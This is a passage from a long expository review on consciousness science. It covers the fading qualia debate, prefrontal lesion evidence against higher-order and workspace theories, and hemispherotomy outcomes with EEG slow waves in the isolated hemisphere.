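Chalmers can narrow his claim to say that nobody makes such a mistake when the processes for judging that particular experience are intact. Anton's syndrome does not refute this, because those processes are probably damaged in patients who have it. But it is no longer obvious that Joe's are intact. Mogensen reports Ned Block's objection that if Joe's introspection gives completely wrong answers, it is natural to say that it has gone wrong. Chalmers says that it is working because it functions exactly as it did before. That assumes that healthy introspection depends only on function, which someone who thinks neurons matter will deny.

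Unlike Joe, the patients walk into things, get questions wrong about what is in front of them and invent answers. Their brains have damage that explains these errors. Their cases make it easier to accept that someone could be badly wrong about their experience, but they do not show that this can happen without any change in how the brain functions.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that healthy people make mistakes as large as Joe's. Some say they constantly experience a wide, detailed visual scene, along with the feeling of their shoes and the hum of the room. Others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. If their experiences are much alike, at least one group is badly wrong. Checking does not help, because thinking about your feet may create the feeling you are checking for, just as opening a refrigerator turns on the light. Schwitzgebel adds that the replacement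 story makes introspection an unfair test, because if introspection receives the same signals as before, it will produce the same answer whatever has happened to the experience.

Schwitzgebel's point about the signals does not depend on how difficult the question is. It would still apply even if a defender of Chalmers were right that people disagree about the richness of experience because that question is unusually difficult, whereas Joe is wrong about something as simple as whether a shirt looks bright.

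Mogensen tries to avoid the conclusion that Joe's experience either disappears suddenly or fades as chips replace his neurons. Suppose that experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity. The pattern stays the same as the neurons are replaced, but it becomes less and less clear whether it still counts as brain activity. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace the bronze with gold bit by bit, at some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, paler one. There is therefore no stage at which he is definitely conscious and definitely wrong about his experience.

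Mogensen's view implies that there could be no fact about whether someone is conscious, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to understand. Mogensen also has to explain what happens if surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first. The natural answer is that Joe loses his sight but keeps his hearing, and so is blind without noticing. Mogensen avoids this by supposing that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Replacing the visual neurons would then not remove his sight, because the overall pattern is unchanged. Mogensen notes that if this reply fails, Chalmers must still explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness is harder to accept than Anton's syndrome.

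The fading qualia argument is about replacing neurons, but strokes and surgery only remove them, so even if the argument succeeds, it does not imply that experience survives brain damage. Chalmers accepts that experience fades in ordinary life, such as when someone falls asleep, but then the person's abilities and judgements change too. GY lost the ability to avoid lamp-posts as well as his sense of seeing them. A patient who loses tissue and still passes every test also differs from Joe, since the surviving parts of the brain must be working differently.

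## Removing the frontal lobes: does experience survive?

Some people have lost large parts of both frontal lobes and still passed ordinary tests of vision. Most of the missing tissue was prefrontal cortex, which lies in front of the areas that control movement. It helps people plan, keep information in mind, hold back unsuitable actions and monitor their own thinking. Some leading theories of consciousness also give it a central role in experience, so these patients should be a good test of them.

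### Theories of the front and the back

Global workspace theory holds that a perception becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, so that the person can remember it, reason about it and talk about it. According to *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, the theory predicts that every conscious experience involves a network of frontal and parietal areas, along with high-level sensory areas.

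Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it, through a second mental state about the first (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025, *Higher-order theories of consciousness*). Most defenders expect the prefrontal cortex to produce these second states, because it does much of the brain's monitoring.

According to recurrent processing theory, people see something consciously when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones and the activity keeps circulating. This can happen entirely within sensory cortex, so on this theory experience does not need the prefrontal cortex.

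Integrated information theory, which ties experience to how far a system works as a single whole, places experience mainly at the back of the cortex.

Defenders of these four theories and a fifth debated in public in 2022, but Mudrik (2025) notes that researchers still have not converged on any of them.

### Three patients

In 1930 the surgeon Walter Dandy removed a tumour and much of both frontal lobes from a New York stockbroker. The neurologist Richard Brickner (1936) described him as "patient A" in *The Intellectual Functions Of The Frontal Lobes*. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back*, report that he lost areas 8 to 12, 16, 24, 32, 33 and 45 to 47 on both sides, which they count as the complete prefrontal cortex. The numbers come from Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map of the cortex. Dandy spared area 6, just in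 front of the motor cortex, and Broca's area, which is important for speech.

Patient A toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual about him, until someone drew attention to him. Kozuch (2013), in *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness*, says that he had become childlike in intelligence and behaviour and boasted even more than he used to. But tests of perception found nothing wrong with his vision, and Patient A never mentions that the world looks different in Brickner's long quotations from him.

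K.M. fractured his skull at 16, damaging both frontal lobes. He developed severe epilepsy and became violent and forgetful. When he was 27, the surgeon Wilder Penfield removed more tissue from both sides, and in 1940 Donald Hebb and Penfield described the result. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) reports that K.M.'s score on one intelligence test rose from 83 to 94 within two months, and on another from 63 to 71. He could repeat digits backwards and sort things into categories. His temper improved, and he served in the army until he had a seizure. Practice probably explains some of the higher scores. The first test also had two versions, and he tended to do better on the second, which he took after the operation. But there is no sign that the operation made him worse.

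It is unclear how much of the frontal lobes K.M. lost. Boly and colleagues describe a nearly complete removal of the prefrontal cortex on both sides. Loring and Meador quote the original estimate of a third of the frontal lobes' mass. The prefrontal cortex makes up well over a third of the frontal lobes, so the two descriptions conflict unless the skull fracture had already destroyed much of the prefrontal cortex.

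The third man was 81 when Mataró and colleagues (2001) described him in *Long-term effects of bilateral frontal brain lesion*. Sixty years earlier, an iron bar had gone through both his frontal lobes. According to Boly and colleagues, it damaged areas 10, 11, 24, 25, 32 and 45 to 47 on both sides, and areas 6 and 44 on the right. They do not list areas 8 and 9, which are high on the outer surface of the prefrontal cortex. He married, brought up two children, had a career and never complained of trouble with perception.

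Patient A's tumour and K.M.'s eleven years of epilepsy may have given other brain tissue time to take over before surgery. The man with the iron bar was injured suddenly, without that time to adapt, but the published examination took place six decades later, so it provides little evidence about his first months after the injury.

In 1949 Robert Heath and colleagues tested vision more systematically, examining 23 psychiatric patients before and after surgeons removed various prefrontal areas on both sides. They used letter charts, tests of colour vision and, to detect blind spots, small white objects against a black screen in a candle-lit room. Kozuch reports that none of the 23 had lost any part of the visual field, sharpness of sight or colour vision. Three of them had lost the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer surface, where many higher-order theorists expect to find the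 states that make perceptions conscious.

### The lesion argument

Kozuch uses these cases to argue against higher-order theories. In outline, his argument is:

1. If the theory is true, a person needs certain prefrontal areas in order to see consciously.
2. Destroying those areas should therefore remove much of the person's visual experience, and somebody should notice.
3. People with large prefrontal lesions show no such loss.
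4. So the theory is probably false.

Boly and colleagues apply similar reasoning to all theories that place experience in the front of the brain. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex is only a background condition, which can influence what a person experiences without supplying any of it. Boly's co-authors include Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory, so the group has a stake in the answer.

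Comparing the front of the cortex with the back strengthens the case. Damage at the back can take away a particular kind of experience, such as colour, or the ability to recognise faces. When surgeons electrically stimulate the back of the cortex, patients often report flashes, touches or movement, whereas stimulating most of the frontal cortex seldom changes what they experience. The back therefore probably supplies most of the contents of vision. Higher-order theorists can agree, since some versions of their theory hold that sensory areas supply the content and the prefrontal cortex only makes it conscious.

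Boly and colleagues also cite a study of people in a vegetative state after a head injury. Of those still in that state a year later, 98% had damage to the rear of the corpus callosum, which connects the back of one hemisphere with the back of the other. Frontal damage did not predict who would recover. But patients have stayed conscious after surgeons cut the corpus callosum to treat epilepsy, so this damage cannot by itself explain the loss of consciousness and was probably a sign of widespread injury. As Boly and colleagues acknowledge, hardly anyone has broad damage to the back of the cortex on both sides and nowhere else, so there is no case like patient A's for the back of the brain.

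### How much was left?

The simplest reply is that the patients had enough prefrontal cortex left to support experience. The subtitle of Brickner's book describes patient A's operation as a "partial" removal of both lobes. But "partial" may only mean that the motor and speech areas remained, in which case A could still have lost the whole prefrontal cortex. The reply works better for K.M. and the man with the iron bar, who may both have kept much of their prefrontal cortex.

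Michel, in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, adds that the published cases are a biased sample. An injury that destroyed the entire prefrontal cortex on both sides would probably kill most people, and the survivors might be unable to do any tests. Researchers can study only patients who lost less of it, and often do so long after the injury.

In a reply published alongside the article by Boly and colleagues, Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau argued that redundancy among prefrontal areas may hide the loss of any one of them, a point Michel takes up. There is some evidence of this kind of compensation. In 2010 Bradley Voytek and colleagues found that in people with prefrontal damage on one side, the intact side often became more active when they answered correctly.

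Kozuch doubts that compensation could be complete enough. On his reading of higher-order theories, an ordinary view of a room requires a great many higher-order states, one for each colour, shape and distance. Nearly all of these would need a duplicate elsewhere in the brain, and he sees no reason why evolution would have provided so many. He also points out that the patients' other problems persisted. Patient A remained childlike, which Kozuch finds hard to explain if the brain could restore whatever he needed for conscious vision.

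The brain may have better backups for some functions than for others. If Bhatla and colleagues are right that the hippocampus normally contributes to conscious vision, other tissue must have taken over that role in H.M., although his memory never recovered. Nobody has shown a similar takeover after prefrontal damage, but lasting trouble with planning is not good evidence that the brain failed to compensate in other ways.

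### Would anyone have noticed?

The third premise assumes that a serious loss of experience would have been noticed. Michel questions this because brain damage can also make people unaware of what they have lost. Depending on the study, between 19% and 88% of people who are blind in half of their visual field do not realise it. Michel thinks prefrontal damage is especially likely to have this effect, since the prefrontal cortex helps people monitor themselves.

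Doctors can also overlook large changes in a patient. Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman, survived an iron rod through the front of his brain in 1848, and the surgeon Henry Bigelow soon declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Loring and Meador recount that Gage's own doctor did not describe in detail how much he had changed until 1868. Before then, 11 of the 14 references to the case in American medical journals followed Bigelow's account.

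But Gage's doctors had missed a change of character, which is hard to detect in someone they had not known. Blind spots are much easier to find. Heath and colleagues tested their patients' vision rather than waiting for complaints, and a patient who was unaware of a blind spot would still have failed to report an object in it. Their results are good evidence that prefrontal removal does not cause anything like partial blindness. They are weaker evidence about subtler changes, because a person might still read the bottom line of a letter chart even if the letters looked less vivid than they used to.

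Michel raises the more radical objection that no patient's spontaneous report could count against global workspace theory or higher-order theories, even in principle. Suppose a patient says she sees red. According to global workspace theory, she can say so only because the information has become widely available in her brain. According to higher-order theories, her report shows that she is aware of seeing red. Either way, her report is evidence that the mechanism the theory requires is still working.

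This protects the theories only by weakening their connection to the prefrontal cortex. If patient A had no prefrontal cortex left and could still report what he saw, some other part of the brain was making the information available. Global workspace theory might be compatible with that, and at least one higher-order theorist, Rocco Gennaro, already thinks higher-order states can occur outside the prefrontal cortex. But the claim that all conscious vision depends on the prefrontal cortex would be false. To defend that claim, Michel still needs some of patient A's prefrontal cortex to have survived.

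Patients who don't respond may still be conscious. Severe damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, can cause akinetic mutism, in which patients follow people with their eyes but don't speak or obey instructions. Kozuch cites a woman who recovered and said that she had been able to follow conversations but had "nothing to say". She was apparently conscious but had lost the motivation to respond.

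### Raised thresholds and misplaced confidence

Harder tests do find differences after prefrontal damage. In 2009 Antoine Del Cul and colleagues briefly showed people a digit, followed by a mask, a ring of other characters that could hide it. A longer gap between the two makes the digit easier to see. Kozuch (2021), in *Underwhelming force*, reports that patients with prefrontal damage needed a gap about 20 milliseconds longer than healthy people before they said they had seen the digit. Masks often work at gaps of 60 to 100 milliseconds, so this is a noticeable difference, but only for a stimulus that everyone finds hard to see. According to Michel, the damage affected patients' reports of how visible the digit was more than their ability to identify it.

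In 2019, Itxaso Colás and colleagues tested how well patients could see faint striped patches. Those with more damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, or to a bundle of fibres connecting the frontal and parietal lobes, needed more contrast to see them. In an earlier experiment by Francisco Barceló and colleagues, people with damage to one frontal lobe watched a rapid stream of triangles and missed more of the upside-down ones than healthy people did.

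In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues studied how well people judge their own vision. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of healthy volunteers for up to 20 minutes. The volunteers then said whether a masked square was to the left or right of a triangle and rated how clearly they had seen the shapes. The pulses lowered the clarity ratings without making the answers less accurate. In 2017 Daniel Bor and colleagues tried to reproduce the impairment in how people judged their own vision, and failed, so this result is uncertain.

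Stephen Fleming and colleagues (2014) asked people which of two circles contained more dots and how confident they were. Patients with damage near the front of the prefrontal cortex were worse at telling when they were likely to be right, but had no such difficulty judging their own memory. This shows that the damage impaired their knowledge of how well they had seen, which is different from making them see less.

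### What kind of loss would the theory predict?

Kozuch argues that these results are too small to support higher-order theories. If a perception is conscious only because a higher-order state is about it, losing that state should make the perception disappear from experience. A patient who lost even a tenth of her higher-order states would lose a tenth of what she normally sees. She might see some patches without colour, or see nothing at all in some places.

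Kozuch also expects the gaps to move around. Many prefrontal neurons help represent several different things, and neighbouring neurons often do not represent neighbouring parts of the visual field. Damage should therefore leave scattered gaps, perhaps in colour at one moment and in shape or movement the next. Someone would probably notice if a patient lived with this for years.

Kozuch then counts what the patients in the masking experiment lost. When they missed the digit, they still saw the mask, the background and its colour. At most, they lost the experience of the digit's shape and what kind of thing it was. In the experiment with magnetic pulses, the masks were stars in the same places as the square and triangle, so a volunteer who missed a shape would have seen a star there instead. Kozuch concludes that people in these studies lost at most two conscious states, while the theory predicts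 that they would lose many.

This is a strong argument against theories in which each part of a visual scene needs its own higher-order state. It has less force against the idea that the prefrontal cortex amplifies sensory signals or selects which of them become conscious. If it amplifies them, damage should make faint stimuli disappear first rather than leave gaps in the scene, and prefrontal patients do have trouble with faint and brief stimuli. Lau and the philosopher Richard Brown have proposed a version of higher-order theory in which the higher-order state determines how intense an experience is, so damage might make everything less vivid. Kozuch assumes that examiners would have discovered any dramatic change, but a general loss of vividness might not be dramatic.

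Patient A is still a problem for the amplifier idea. Partial damage might only turn the amplifier down, but he seems to have lost nearly all of his prefrontal cortex, and he could still see well enough to pass for normal among neurologists. Either the back of his brain could produce experience without the prefrontal cortex, or enough prefrontal tissue remained. The masking experiments fit both possibilities, because the prefrontal cortex also directs attention, and poorer attention would make a brief digit harder to see even if the back of the brain could produce experience alone.

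### Interfering with a working brain

Temporarily disrupting the prefrontal cortex avoids one weakness of the lesion cases, because it leaves other areas little time to take over. In 2017 Imran Quraishi and colleagues described a patient who became unresponsive, with a "dazed, fixed look", when doctors stimulated the outer surface of both frontal lobes at once. Kozuch objects that an unresponsive patient may still be conscious, as people with akinetic mutism seem to be, and that strong stimulation may spread to sensory areas.

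Michel cites a 2018 experiment in which Dinesh Pal and colleagues woke anaesthetised rats by applying a drug to the prefrontal cortex. Applying it to two parietal areas did not wake them. The prefrontal cortex can evidently help restore wakefulness, but so can the brainstem and thalamus, which most researchers do not think supply the contents of vision.

Michel also explains why stimulating the frontal lobes may appear to do nothing. Surgeons usually wait for patients to say that something has changed, and a patient who suddenly neglects the left side of space may have nothing to report. In 2005 Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues stimulated a bundle of fibres that leads to the prefrontal cortex while a patient tried to mark the middle of lines. The marks shifted to one side, which nobody would have noticed without the task.

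Some prefrontal theories require the prefrontal cortex to carry information about what people see. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) reports brain recordings from 256 people, which a neutral consortium used to test predictions that defenders of the two theories had agreed on in advance. The lower part of the frontal lobe carried some information about what people were seeing. But the prefrontal cortex carried little about certain features of the images, and it generally lacked the burst of activity that global workspace theory predicts when an image disappears. Integrated information theory also failed a test, because areas at the back of the cortex did not stay synchronised as it predicts.

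*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 articles on recordings from electrodes inside people's brains. These electrodes can detect much weaker signals than a scanner or electrodes on the scalp, so when they find no prefrontal activity, that is stronger evidence that there is none. Yet Stockart and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about whether the activity that goes with experience includes the prefrontal cortex. Doctors place the electrodes where they expect to find the source of a patient's epilepsy, which often leaves the occipital and parietal lobes poorly covered. Even a perfect recording could not show whether experience depends on the prefrontal activity that accompanies it.

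*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a more direct test in monkeys and mice. The researchers plan to interfere with the prefrontal cortex and check how well they can still use activity in the parietal cortex to work out what an animal is looking at. If they can't, the prefrontal cortex must be doing more than helping the animal to respond. If they can, the animal may still be seeing normally, or its parietal cortex may be carrying information that the animal does not experience, as G.K.'s visual areas did when they responded to faces he said were not there.

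## Living with one hemisphere, and the hemisphere left behind

Patient A lost the front of both hemispheres, while some people with severe epilepsy lose the use of one whole hemisphere through surgery. In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove the hemisphere. In a hemispherotomy, they leave most of it in the skull with its blood supply, but cut the fibres that connect it to the other hemisphere and to the deeper parts of the brain. Seizures can then no longer spread from the diseased side to the healthy one.

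Both operations show what a person can do and experience with one hemisphere. Hemispherotomy also leaves behind a large piece of living cortex that receives almost nothing from the senses and cannot control movement. Researchers have begun to ask whether this cortex could have experiences of its own.

### Who has these operations

Walter Dandy, who operated on patient A, removed the right hemisphere from several people with brain tumours in the 1920s. According to *‘To improve is to change’—but is it safe?*, the first report of a hemispherectomy for seizures appeared in 1938, and Theodore Rasmussen later proposed disconnecting the hemisphere instead of removing it. Most surgeons now prefer disconnection because it causes fewer complications.

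About a third of children with epilepsy eventually stop responding to drugs, but the operation is an option only if the seizures come from one badly damaged hemisphere. *Two-year outcomes following modified transsylvian peri-insular hemispherotomy* describes 32 consecutive patients aged between 15 months and 19 years. Nine had a stroke around birth, and eight had a malformed hemisphere. Seven had Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere, and four had Sturge-Weber syndrome, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the brain. The other four had a head injury or a later stroke. A year after surgery, none of the patients had disabling seizures.

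*Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery* gives a lower success rate, with 73% of patients free of seizures. It adds that surgeons generally operate only on people who have already lost useful movement in the opposite hand. The hemisphere these patients lose was therefore already doing much less than a healthy one.

### One hemisphere for a few minutes

The Wada test shows what happens when a working hemisphere briefly stops. *Roles of fMRI and Wada tests in the presurgical evaluation* traces it to 1949, when Juhn Wada injected the barbiturate sodium amobarbital into a patient's carotid artery to stop a prolonged seizure. The patient temporarily could not speak, and doctors realised they could use the drug before surgery to find out which hemisphere handles language.

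Doctors first check that the drug will not flow into the other hemisphere or the brainstem. They then inject it into the artery on one side until the opposite arm and leg go limp and slow electrical waves appear on the injected side of the brain. The patient has to count, name objects, read and repeat sentences before the drug wears off. *Language Lateralization by Passive Auditory fMRI in Presurgical Assessment* describes a version in which these tasks take less than five minutes. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Language Mapping in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* explains that patients become mute if the drug reaches the hemisphere dominant for speech, but can go on talking if it reaches the other one.

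A person can therefore be awake and hold a conversation while most of one hemisphere is inactive, before the brain has had time to reorganise. Much of that hemisphere's visual cortex keeps working during the test because the carotid artery usually supplies little of the occipital lobe.

The test can also produce the unawareness that strokes sometimes cause. *Anosognosia and asomatognosia* describes 62 patients tested while the hemisphere not dominant for language was anaesthetised. 88% did not know that they were paralysed, and 82% at some point thought their own hand was someone else's. In a second series of 32 patients, 23 believed that both their arms were in the air. These people were conscious and could answer questions, but their experience of their bodies, or at least their beliefs about them, had changed within minutes.

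### What people lose and keep

Like Nico, people who have had either operation cannot see the half of the visual field opposite the lost hemisphere, and they usually have a weak arm and leg on that side. Most people who could walk before the operation can walk afterwards, but they lose any fine movements they still had in the weak hand and foot. This is because each hemisphere helps control the trunk and legs on both sides, whereas finger movements depend almost entirely on the opposite hemisphere.

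Intelligence varies far more. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) lists the IQ scores of 22 people who had hemispherotomies in Bonn. The scores ranged from 47 to 102, with a median of 77, compared with an average of 100 in the general population. Only two people scored above 85.

The highest and lowest scorers had the same diagnosis, a brain cavity of the kind a stroke around birth can leave. Both had lost the use of the right hemisphere. The woman who scored 102 had about 660 cubic centimetres of damaged tissue, and the man who scored 47 had about 440. So neither the side nor the amount of damage explains the difference in their scores.

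The median verbal IQ in the Bonn group was about 80 whichever hemisphere the surgeons had disconnected. If language had stayed in the left hemisphere, the people whose left hemisphere was disconnected should have had much lower verbal scores. Verbal IQ was higher than performance IQ, which measures visual reasoning and speed, in 18 of the 21 people who had separate scores.

Neuropsychologists call this effect crowding. When the left hemisphere is damaged early, language develops in the right hemisphere and takes over tissue that would otherwise handle visual and spatial tasks, so those abilities suffer. In *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, Bisten, Grün and colleagues (2025) looked for physical signs of crowding in 22 people from Bonn. They counted someone as showing crowding if their verbal IQ was at least 10 points above their performance IQ. Among people who had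 lost the left hemisphere, those with crowding had more uniform water diffusion along the right arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres involved in language, than those without it. More uniform diffusion is a rough sign of better organised fibres.

A verbal advantage after surgery on the right does not have to result from crowding, because losing the right hemisphere could itself impair spatial abilities. Performance tests may also underestimate the abilities of people with one weak hand, since some of these tests involve arranging objects within a time limit.

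### Language, side and age

In the Bonn group, the three people whose verbal IQ was lower than their performance IQ had all lost the left hemisphere to Rasmussen's encephalitis. Their seizures began at five or six, and they had surgery between the ages of 12 and 19. One had a performance IQ of 100 and a verbal IQ of 68. Bisten and colleagues note that the left hemisphere normally becomes dominant for language before the age of five or six, so these three had probably established language there before they fell ill. Most of the others who had lost the left hemisphere had damage from around birth. Three people are too few to prove it, but we would expect this pattern if language moves to the other hemisphere more easily before it has settled on one side.

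Even when language moves to the right hemisphere early in life, the move may not be complete. The British Psychological Society reports on EB, who lost his left hemisphere in childhood. At 17 his everyday language seemed almost normal, but Laura Danelli and colleagues tested him thoroughly and found subtle problems with grammar. He was also worse than normal at naming pictures and at reading words borrowed from other languages.

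*The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* describes 40 patients, whose language and verbal IQ were better after operations on the hemisphere not dominant for language than after operations on the dominant one. This difference does not show how much language loss the surgery itself caused. Four of the six children whose recovery Varadkar and Tisdall summarise already had trouble with language before their left-sided operations.

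### Separating the operation from the disease

A low IQ after surgery is a poor measure of what a healthy hemisphere can do alone. *Cognitive performance in distinct groups of children undergoing epilepsy surgery* found that children whose disease affected a whole hemisphere already had lower scores before surgery than children with more limited epilepsy, but also had the most potential to improve afterwards. Their seizures and medication may have disrupted the healthier hemisphere.

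The disease may also affect both sides of the brain. In hemimegalencephaly, one hemisphere is abnormally large and malformed. According to *Hemispherotomy in Infants with Hemimegalencephaly*, 70% to 92% of people with this condition have a moderate or severe intellectual disability long after surgery. They tend to do better if they have no malformation in the other hemisphere, had epilepsy for a shorter time and have no seizures after the operation.

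*Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* describes a similarly wide range of outcomes. Six patients, about a quarter of the group, were too severely impaired to take part in ordinary social life. Several of them had been severely impaired before surgery. Two others had finished university and held driving licences.

*Does etiology really matter for epilepsy surgery outcome?* concludes that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to separate the effects of seizures, drugs, genes and the underlying disease on a child's thinking. Comparing people before and after surgery at least shows what changed around the time of the operation. But stable scores after the loss of a diseased hemisphere do not mean that surgeons could disconnect a healthy one without harming the person's abilities.

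### Adults who lose a hemisphere

Adults should be a better test of what one hemisphere can do without childhood reorganisation. McGovern, Moosa and colleagues (2019), in *Hemispherectomy in adults and adolescents*, reviewed 47 people who had surgery at 16 or older. Of the 19 who completed psychological testing, 17 stayed the same or improved.

These results are less informative about adult brains than they seem, because 41 of the 47 patients had their brain injury before age ten. In Cleveland Clinic's *Performing Hemispherectomy in Adulthood Doesn’t Compromise Seizure Freedom Rates* (2019), Moosa says that most of them were in effect childhood candidates who had surgery late. He thinks age at injury, not age at surgery, determines whether language moves to the other hemisphere. This fits the Bonn patients. One man was 33 when surgeons disconnected his left hemisphere, but his verbal IQ was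 90, probably because his brain had been damaged early in life.

The operation can still remove abilities that the damaged hemisphere had kept. In McGovern and colleagues' group, people who could walk unaided beforehand and whose movement pathways had not wasted away were more likely to move less well afterwards. One person lost the ability to produce speech, although a Wada test had suggested that language was in the other hemisphere. *Aphasia after hemispherectomy in an adult with early onset epilepsy and hemiplegia* describes a similar case, a 55-year-old man who had injured his left hemisphere in a road accident at the age of five. He kept talking during a Wada test of that hemisphere, but could no longer produce speech after surgeons disconnected it. Both hemispheres had probably been contributing to his language, since the right could support speech for the few minutes of the test but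 could not fully replace the left.

A better example of adult loss is E.C., a right-handed man of 47 whom Aaron Smith described in 1966. Surgeons had removed his left hemisphere because of a tumour. At first he could say little beyond isolated words, swear words and short emotional phrases, but he could follow simple instructions. Over the following months he regained some speech and could sing familiar songs. The tumour may have given his right hemisphere some time to adapt, but he had grown up with language in the left. Losing that hemisphere took away most of his speech, but he was still plainly conscious.

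*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes MA, a boy in Paris who developed Rasmussen's encephalitis at 13 and had his right hemisphere surgically disconnected about eight months later, at 14. At 17 he was attending an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. He had the usual weakness and loss of sight on the left, but he could walk, run and draw.

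So a person can be conscious with one hemisphere even if their brain did not reorganise in early childhood. Early reorganisation mainly affects which abilities the person has, especially language.

### An island of awareness

One hemisphere is enough for consciousness when it is connected to the rest of the nervous system, which raises the question of whether the hemisphere disconnected by a hemispherotomy is also conscious. Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that receives no sensory input from the body or the outside world and cannot be expressed through movement. If an isolated hemisphere supported one, the patient could not tell anyone about it, because the hemisphere that speaks would have no access to it. Philosophers would also have to decide whether the patient was one subject or two, as they do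 with split-brain patients.

Other conditions show that consciousness can survive the loss of most contact with the world. People under the anaesthetic ketamine can have vivid experiences while unresponsive and largely cut off from their senses. Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, can leave patients completely paralysed and without much of their sensation, yet some later remember being vividly conscious. But these people still have a brainstem connected to the cortex, and an isolated hemisphere loses that connection too.

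Bayne and colleagues explain that the importance of this loss depends on how the deeper brain structures enable experience. These structures may only put the cortex into a state in which it can produce experience. In that case, something else, such as electrical or chemical stimulation, might do the same job, just as a cigarette or lightning can start a forest fire. Alternatively, activity in the deeper structures may be part of the physical basis of experience, in which case cortex alone could never be conscious, however active it was.

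The isolation is also not always complete. Bayne and colleagues mention that a few connections may remain through the hypothalamus and the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross. In some patients, fibres carrying smell signals still reach the disconnected cortex. The hemispheres also share a blood circulation, which can make brain scans harder to interpret.

### Slow waves in ten children

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, examined electrical recordings from ten children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and only the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side in the other three, so not all the results come from an entire isolated hemisphere.

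The children were between 2 and 11 years old at the first recording. They lay awake in bed or in a parent's arms, some watching cartoons, while 19 electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The second recording took place seven months to almost three years after surgery. Colombo and colleagues excluded stretches of EEG with epileptic discharges, which could have distorted the results.

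After surgery, the isolated hemisphere produced prominent slow waves below 2 Hz (two cycles per second), and their power had increased in all ten children. The other hemisphere showed no significant increase, even though it had also lost its connections across the corpus callosum. The slow waves were therefore probably caused by the loss of input from below the cortex, not the loss of input from the opposite hemisphere.

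Animal experiments support this explanation. A piece of cortex about the size of a single fold develops slow waves at about 1 Hz when researchers cut it off from the rest of the brain. A much smaller piece is active only occasionally. A large sheet of cortex may produce slow waves whenever it receives no outside input.

### The spectral exponent

Colombo and colleagues also measured how the whole range of frequencies changed. EEG signals contain slow and fast waves mixed together, and their power usually falls as frequency rises. If P(f) is the power at frequency f, the overall pattern roughly follows

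P(f) ≈ A × fᵝ

where A is a constant and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log P(f) ≈ log A + β log f

If we plot power against frequency with both axes on a logarithmic scale, we get approximately a straight line with slope β. Waves at 10 Hz have a hundredth of the power of waves at 1 Hz if β is −2, and a thousandth if β is −3. A more negative β means a steeper line and a signal more dominated by slow waves.

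Before fitting the line, the researchers removed peaks caused by regular rhythms. The slope has an advantage over slow-wave strength alone because missing tissue can weaken the whole signal without changing the balance between slow and fast waves. In earlier research, the slope was steep in deep sleep, in some kinds of general anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. It also helped identify consciousness in people who could not respond, including people dreaming under ketamine.

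After surgery, the exponent on the isolated side became more negative in all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared it with recordings from 44 children without neurological problems who had taken a daytime nap. Sleep researchers divide sleep without rapid eye movements into stages N1, N2 and N3, from lightest to deepest. The results were as follows:

| Part of the cortex | Before surgery | After surgery |
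|---|---|---|
| Side that surgeons disconnected | Similar to N1 | Between N2 and N3 |
| Opposite side | Closest to wakefulness | Closest to wakefulness |

The disconnected side was already somewhat slow before surgery, probably because of the disease, but the operation changed it much more. Its exponent also reached values that earlier studies found in deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state.

The isolated cortex differed from cortex in normal deep sleep, however. It had no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus. Its slow waves were smaller and longer, and it stayed in this condition while the rest of the brain was awake. Colombo and colleagues had no night recordings from the children, so they could not check whether the isolated side changed when the children slept.

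### Why slow waves do not settle the matter

During slow waves, many cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together. This interrupts the complex exchange of signals that several theories of consciousness require. That interruption is the main reason to think the isolated cortex has little or no experience.

But sleepers in a similar state sometimes have experiences. Colombo and colleagues cite studies in which researchers repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep. Depending on the study, people described a dream after 12% to 45% of awakenings and reported no experience after 22% to 50%. After the rest, they felt that they had been dreaming but could not say about what. In N3, the deepest stage, a recent survey found no reported experience in about 70% of cases. A steep exponent therefore makes experience less likely but does not rule it out.

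The details of the waves somewhat strengthen the case against experience in the isolated cortex. Sleepers more often report a dream after large, abrupt slow waves, which probably come from bursts of arousal in deeper parts of the brain, and more often report nothing after small, shallow waves that arise locally in the cortex. The waves in the isolated cortex seem to be small and local, but Colombo and colleagues would need more electrodes to confirm this.

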